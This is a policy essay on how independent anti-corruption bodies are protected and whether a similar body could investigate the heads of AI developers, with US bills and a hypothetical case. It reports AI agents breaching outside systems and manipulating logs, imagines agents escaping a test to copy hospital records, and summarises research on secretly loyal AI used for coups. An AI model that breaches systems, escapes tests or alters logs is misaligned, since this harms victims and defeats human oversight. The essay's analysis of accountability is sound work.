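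Furness dropped the inquiry into Brereton's defence ties in July. *Systemic corruption at the NACC is a culture, not a legalistic nuance* (Begley, 2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that she considered the matter personal to Brereton and therefore thought his resignation had made the inquiry unnecessary. She cited the cost to taxpayers as well. The NACC had also changed its rules so that commissioners must tell one another about relevant interests. Before that, the law required them to tell a minister, and Brereton's closest colleagues reportedly did not know about his continuing work.

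The new rule is useful, but ending the inquiry on resignation lets an official avoid a finding by leaving. The law allowed Furness to publish a finding, and a short one would have taken little extra work because she had already prepared draft conclusions. It would also have given Brereton a chance to clear his name. In October 2026 the Australian Government said it intended to recommend a serving judge, Robert McClelland, as the next commissioner.

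### Removal and funding

The inspector could investigate Brereton, report and make recommendations, but her statutory functions did not include dismissing him. He stayed in office for 20 months after the misconduct finding. That may be the right result for an error without bad intent. A rule that made it easy to dismiss him would also make it easy to dismiss a commissioner who had annoyed the government.

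New South Wales gave its anti-corruption commissioner strong protection from the start. The explanatory note to the NSW Parliament's *Independent Commission Against Corruption 1988* (1988), the bill that created ICAC, says that only an address of both houses of parliament can remove the commissioner. The bill also set up a joint parliamentary committee to monitor the commission between crises. This approach works best when no single party controls both houses. India's Lokpal has the further safeguard of an inquiry by the Supreme Court.

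The Jakarta Statement on Principles for Anti-Corruption Agencies is the closest thing to an international standard. It was drafted in November 2012 at a meeting hosted by Indonesia's Corruption Eradication Commission, the KPK, in partnership with two United Nations agencies. Participants came from 30 countries (UNODC, 2012) and included more than a dozen current and former heads of anti-corruption agencies. The statement is not binding, but an international association of such agencies endorsed it, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Jakarta Statement on Principles for Anti-Corruption Agencies* (2015).

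One of the 16 principles gives the head of an agency security of tenure and allows dismissal only through a legal procedure like the one that protects a chief justice. Others call for adequate, reliable funding and for the agency to control its own budget. The heads of Australia's anti-corruption commissions have adopted a similar position, and NACC's *Fundamental principles* includes "a sufficient and predictable budget".

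The Lokpal does well on removal by these principles, but the government took five years to appoint its first chairperson. The IOPC depends on the Home Office, which planned deep cuts to its budget. By contrast, the Justice Department had to pay the costs of American independent counsels, which protected them from budget cuts but gave them little reason to finish. A parliament could avoid the worst of both problems by fixing a basic budget for several years and keeping a separate reserve for large cases, with an auditor to check how investigators spend it.

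Protection in an ordinary statute lasts only as long as the legislature wants it to. Indonesia's parliament later changed the law governing the KPK. A protest statement published by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of anti-corruption groups, said the bill was one of the fastest the country had ever passed. It quoted a newspaper that called the changes a "legislative assault", and asked Indonesia to respect the principles that the KPK had helped bring about. Putting a body in the constitution makes it harder to weaken, but also harder to repair, as France has found with its trial court for ministers.

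### Does formal independence produce results?

Nobody knows how much these protections improve an agency's work. U4's *Assessing compliance with the Jakarta Principles*, a brief from an anti-corruption research centre, says there is little evidence on whether such agencies are effective at all. It describes the principles as working assumptions drawn from practitioners' experience. Heads of agencies know a lot about what obstructs them, but they have an interest in longer terms and bigger budgets. U4 proposes grading agencies on how far they comply with the principles, as a first step towards comparing them.

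The comparison of 25 police oversight agencies, a study that France's rights ombudsman helped to fund, does not fill this gap. It linked formal independence to lower staffing, but that does not show whether the independent agencies investigated better.

The bodies in the table show no clear pattern either. The Lokpal has some of the strongest protection against removal but has approved few prosecutions. The Madlanga Commission has some of the weakest, yet its first referrals soon led to arrests and resignations. However, the commission also had the president's backing. The two results are also hard to compare, because an approved prosecution is a much later step than an arrest or a resignation.

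Better research would be difficult to do. Countries often create strong agencies because corruption is already bad, so a simple comparison could make independence look harmful. Convictions are a poor measure of success, because an agency that deters bribery will have fewer bribes to prosecute, while a captured one can convict plenty of junior officials. A grade based on the text of a law would miss a vacant post, or a commissioner who declares a conflict of interest and then stays in the room. Researchers could learn more by following individual allegations from complaint to outcome, and recording who had the power to stop each one and whether they used it.

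## Could such a body investigate the leaders of AI developers?

The Lokpal, the IOPC and France's petitions commission can investigate people because of the public posts they hold, whereas the head of an AI developer holds a private post. Police can already investigate a chief executive for fraud, as they can anyone else, but a body created to investigate AI leaders would need a law, licence, contract or court order that gives it authority over the company or the person.

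### Four legal hooks

The possible legal grounds for an investigation differ in an important way, which is who owes the duty. If only the company owes it, an investigation may end in a fine without any finding about the chief executive.

| Hook | Example | Who owes the duty | Main consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | The ban on lying to a federal agency | Any person, including a chief executive | Prison or a fine |
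| Statutory duties on developers | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act | The company | A fine on the company |
| Licence or contract condition | Terms in a government contract | The company, unless the terms name people | Loss of the licence or contract |
| Court settlement | The Teamsters and UAW decrees | The organisation and its officials | Removal from office, or punishment for contempt |

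Criminal law already covers some of the misconduct AI leaders might commit. Joe Sullivan was security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber when hackers stole user data in 2016. He hid the theft from the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the company's security. A jury convicted him of obstruction in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, who was chief executive then. An AI executive who hid an incident from a regulator could face a similar charge, though the evidence may be clearest against someone more junior.

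Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to widen criminal liability. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack but failed to build reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Prosecutors could therefore cite warnings that a company had ignored. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to "develop responsibly or face prison time". But Hawley's earlier outline, described in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, was about charging companies. A company cannot go to prison, so Murphy's promise depends on whether prosecutors can tie the missing safeguards to a particular executive.

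Blaming the software was already a weak defence before this bill, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. The firm also found that one large AI provider's contracts make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can shift the cost of a lawsuit to the customer, but it cannot transfer criminal guilt.

The AI-specific laws impose duties on companies. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a California emergency agency within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can demand documents, have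 independent experts test a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are substantial, but the fines fall on the company, and so on its shareholders, even if the chief executive hid the incident.

The United States has no licence for training frontier models, so a licence condition would require a new law. Government agencies already buy AI systems, however, and an agency could require in its contract that named executives answer an investigator's questions. Delaware and California similarly obtained commitments on safety and governance in 2025 before letting OpenAI restructure. But the threat to cancel a contract is weak if the agency relies on the model.

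A court settlement can give an outside body the most intrusive powers, as the union monitors showed, but somebody has to sue first, and it matters whom they sue. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI, so a settlement could bind him personally, whereas California is suing only the organisations.

### How Britain writes personal duties for bankers

A law can also assign duties to named executives. Britain's senior managers regime has done this for banks since 2016 and for most other financial firms since 2019. Parliament created it after the financial crisis, when regulators found it hard to hold senior executives responsible for decisions that had passed through several committees.

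A firm must get a regulator's approval before someone takes a senior post such as chief executive. The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person will be in charge of. If the firm later breaks a rule, the regulator checks whose statement covers the area where the breach happened. It can punish that manager if it proves they didn't take the steps someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Managers also have a personal duty to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know. The regulator can fine them or ban them from the industry without having to prove a crime.

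Two cases resemble what might happen at an AI developer. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready. Later that year another regulator decided to ban Jes Staley, a former chief executive of Barclays, for approving a letter that misled the regulator about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

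An equivalent law for AI could require each developer to name an executive, who would then have a duty to report incidents. That executive could become a scapegoat for the chief executive. Britain reduces this risk by giving the chief executive a statement of responsibilities too. The regime would be easier to run for AI than for finance, because there are only a few frontier developers.

### The bills before Congress

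Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on 24 September 2026. The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three could belong to one party. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. It would have no regulatory role and would publish its reports, according to ExecutiveGov.

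The board would have to work "without assigning legal fault or liability". It could probably establish that a chief executive had received a warning and ignored it, because the board's work would include organisational causes, according to ExecutiveGov. That would be a considerable improvement on METR's six days at OpenAI, where the company set the limits. But the board couldn't declare that the chief executive had broken the law, and neither account of the bill describes a power to order anyone else to investigate.

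The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would put a similar board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks. The board would need a majority vote to open an investigation, and its reviews could not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board under the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary and the heads of CISA and the national standards institute would each choose members, so the board would depend heavily on whichever administration was in office.

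The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead rely on private companies called independent verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license. A developer would have to hire one if, over three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would assess the developer's safety framework, governance and handling of risks, including risks from models used only inside the company. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

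Verifiers would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and the department could order an extra assessment after an incident. This is close to the access an investigator of executives would need. But the developer would choose its own verifier, much as OpenAI's board chose WilmerHale. The department could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence from the industry, but a company could still prefer a verifier with a reputation for leniency.

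The bill would do less about individuals. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and a company that missed the deadline could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Only someone who willfully broke an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, or directed another person to break it, could go to prison. The bill's ban on knowingly false statements covers the reports that accompany new models, but not incident reports. Verifiers could refer only violations of the verification section to the attorney general, and the duty to report incidents is in another section. A chief executive who hid an incident would therefore face more legal risk from ordinary criminal law than from the FRONTIER Act.

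| Bill | Who would investigate or act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | A five-member federal board | Introduced in the Senate in September 2026 |
| ROOT CAUSE Act | A board inside CISA | Introduced in the House in November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed private verifiers | Referred to two House committees in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Department of Homeland Security | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
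| AI Agent Accountability Act | Existing prosecutors and attorneys general | Announced in October 2026 |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but the bill's effect on state law is unsettled. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law as targets. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's main sponsors, released a new outline that would keep state laws where they are more protective, but the revised text had not appeared a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

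The definition of an incident could decide whether any of these bills matters in practice. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system. It applies only to systems offered to third parties, and it excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. So the bill might not have covered it. Markey's board might also have had trouble establishing jurisdiction over the breach, unless a company that hosts AI models counts as critical infrastructure.

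### Finding causes instead of blame

The two review-board bills are modeled on aircraft crash investigations, which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) conducts in the United States. Like Markey's proposed board, the NTSB has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three can come from one party. Its job is to find out why a crash happened and how to prevent another. International aviation rules make prevention the only purpose of such an investigation, and American law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

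The reasoning is that a pilot or mechanic will speak more freely to someone who is not trying to punish them. Blaming one person can also hide the real problem. If a tired mechanic fits the wrong bolt, dismissing the mechanic doesn't fix the rota or stop the warehouse from storing two similar bolts side by side. AI incidents often have causes of this kind, such as a gap in a test environment that nobody was responsible for checking.

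This approach is less suitable for determining whether a leader did something wrong on purpose. A crash-style inquiry into a hidden incident would examine why the company's reporting system failed, and might recommend that two people sign every report. If the chief executive had ordered staff to keep quiet, that recommendation would not address the cause. In aviation, the FBI takes over as lead investigator when the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chair, concludes that an intentional crime may have caused a crash.

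Combining incident review and criminal investigation in one body would also make the review less effective. Markey's bill would set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. Engineers would have less reason to use it if the same staff were building a case against their boss, or against them. An executive who expected prosecution could refuse to answer the board's questions by invoking the constitutional right against self-incrimination. American companies don't have that right, so the board could still demand the company's records. It would be sensible for a review board to give criminal investigators its documents but not its interviews, which would also avoid some of the trouble that compelled testimony caused in the Iran-Contra cases.

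The federal government has already tried a review board for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry. In 2024 it reported on a Chinese-linked break-in to Microsoft's email service and concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were examining Chinese hacking of American telephone networks. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. The current bills would establish a new board by statute, which would make it harder for a department to shut down.

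### Proposals aimed at the leaders themselves

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. The group could include the head of a company that builds the AI. The paper describes AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, and leaders who keep the most capable systems for themselves. The remedies it proposes include rules on what AI systems may help with, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the best models.

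These remedies check the models and restrict what leaders can do with them, but they do not include an outside body with the power to direct an investigation of a leader. The review boards would investigate incidents, and the Hawley–Murphy bill comes closer to personal liability but creates no such body. No published proposal appears to specify one for the leaders of AI developers.

A power grab would also be hard to investigate under the existing bills. The FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control over a model, serious harm, and a model that deceives its developer. If a chief executive had a model secretly trained to serve them personally, that might not count as any of these until somebody was hurt. A body meant to investigate power grabs would need to be able to open a case on an employee's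 complaint, even without an incident.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose an AI developer's agents escape from a test in March and copy patient records from a hospital. The security team tells the chief executive within two days. The law requires a report to a regulator within 72 hours, but the company doesn't report the breach until June, when it claims to have only just discovered it. An engineer then alleges that the chief executive ordered the delay so the company could finish raising money from investors.

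A late report proves little by itself, because the company may have learned of the breach late. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten members of Congress noted that OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face breach for a week. OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government portal in June 2026, and Johnson reports that the company learned of it only in August. The case therefore depends on when the chief executive knew, and investigators would need internal messages and security alerts as well as the agents' logs. The lawmakers also noted that the agents had manipulated log files, so investigators would have to compare the company's logs with the hospital's. They might also want access to the model to test the company's explanation of why it noticed nothing.

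| | Panel directing existing agencies | Separate prosecutor | Court-appointed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who opens the case | The panel, after the engineer complains | The attorney general asks for a prosecutor, or a law requires one | The monitor, if the court order covers incident reporting |
| Who gets the logs | Police or federal agents, with a subpoena or warrant | The prosecutor, with a subpoena or warrant | The monitor, under the existing court order |
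| Who gets model access | The agency's experts, if a judge orders it or the company agrees | The prosecutor's experts, on the same terms | The monitor's experts, if the order provides for it |
| Who decides | Ordinary prosecutors, then a criminal court | The prosecutor, then a criminal court | A disciplinary officer, with appeal to the judge |
| Possible result | Conviction | Conviction | Removal from the company |

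A directing panel could help most at the start. Federal agents might see the late report as a matter for the regulator and never ask about the chief executive. The panel could order them to find out who knew about the breach and when, and demand a progress report a month later. It could not give them the expertise to read the logs of several hundred AI agents, so the case might stall while the agency looked for experts. If ordinary prosecutors made the final decision, they could still decline the case. Giving the panel the Lokpal's power over prosecutions would remove that obstacle, but the chief executive's lawyers would have another decision to challenge in court.

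The separate prosecutor would control the case from investigation to trial. They could offer the security chief a lenient deal in return for evidence about the chief executive, which the panel could not do without a prosecutor's help. But under rules like the old American ones, an attorney general who was friendly with the company could decline to request a separate prosecutor. A new office would spend months hiring staff, and in a federal case the president could pardon the chief executive. Even a competent prosecutor might not have enough evidence to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the chief executive would then keep the job.

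A monitor already in place could ask for the messages on the day the engineer complained. The court order could make hiding an incident a ground for removal, with "more likely than not" as the standard of proof. But a company would have a monitor only if it had already settled a lawsuit, so any developer would probably have no monitor when its first serious incident happened. Even with a monitor, the company's lawyers could hold up the messages by claiming that they contained confidential legal advice, as the UAW's lawyers did.

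The FRONTIER Act would change only part of this. The Commerce Department could order the company's verifier to do an extra assessment, and the verifier would have a right to see the messages and logs. The bill requires companies and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but it has no similar rule for raw logs from before an assessment begins. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to preserve all records as soon as they learn of an incident, which would help investigators under any of the three designs.

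### Political misuse, trade secrets and scarce experts

A president could use a body like this to punish an AI executive who had criticised the government, or to threaten one who refused a request. The federal government already has strong powers over AI companies. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and another company sued. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

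This episode suggests that a government will sometimes use its powers in ways that are hard to predict, so there is reason to be careful about creating new ones. But it happened without any outside body, and a panel whose members the president did not control might be harder to misuse than a department that he does. The rules for opening a case matter a lot in preventing misuse. A panel could require a specific allegation against a named person, as the *Heath* judgment suggests, and votes from members chosen by different institutions. Markey's limit of three members from one party is a weaker safeguard, because three members are a majority on a panel of five.

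Trade secrets are a concern because a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars and could help criminals or hostile states. The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable way to protect them. Verifiers would see unredacted material, but the developer could impose security rules narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The public would get a redacted version, and officials could ask the Commerce Department to review any redaction that seemed too broad. An investigation of a chief executive may also need less sensitive material than a safety assessment does, since investigators don't need a copy of the model to find out, for example, when someone read an email.

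Finding technical staff would be harder. AI companies pay far more than governments, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or would like to. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a bill, introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act, that would create a pilot programme to bring specialists from universities, national laboratories and private companies into CISA. Specialists on loan from AI companies would have the same divided loyalty as seconded police officers. METR's review also showed how quickly a small team can come to depend on the company's own models to read its records. A hidden-incident case would probably need only a few technical experts, alongside ordinary investigators who know how to question witnesses and trace messages. Those experts would need to have no ties to the company or its competitors.

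### American law, relocation and existing regulators

*Trump v. Slaughter* makes it risky to protect the members of a federal directing panel from dismissal, which is a practical argument for Markey's information-gathering board. But President Trump dismissed NTSB member Alvin Brown in 2025 despite the agency's status.

A state could avoid this problem, because the ruling concerns the president's powers. California, for example, could create a panel to direct state investigators in cases against AI executives. The FRONTIER Act as introduced might stop a state from giving such a panel special rights to audit developers. But it preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so the panel could probably still direct investigations into fraud or obstruction.

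Companies might move abroad to escape investigation, though leaving entirely would be difficult. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and the FRONTIER Act would apply to companies that do business in the United States. A developer would have to give up its customers in both places to escape both laws, and move its researchers. One executive could leave more easily than a whole company. An executive who moved to a country that does not extradite suspects could avoid a trial, although a regulator could still ban that person from running a company that sells in its market.

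The most serious objection is that existing regulators may be enough, because AI executives, unlike ministers, do not control police budgets or appointments. California sued OpenAI and Florida sued Altman without an outside body ordering them to. If new powers are needed, Congress could give existing agencies more technical staff and put reporting duties on named executives, which would be simpler than creating a panel.

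But AI executives can have influence in other ways. A government may rely on their models for defence and on their companies for tax revenue, and some executives are political allies of the president. A prosecutor who depends on that government may have a reason not to pursue a case against them, much as a police officer does when the suspect is a minister. It is unclear how common this is, because nobody records the investigations that agencies decide not to open. A modest first step would be to require agencies to give an outside panel written reasons when they decline to investigate a serious allegation against the head of a frontier developer. This would cost little and would start to show whether an outside body needs the power to direct such investigations.
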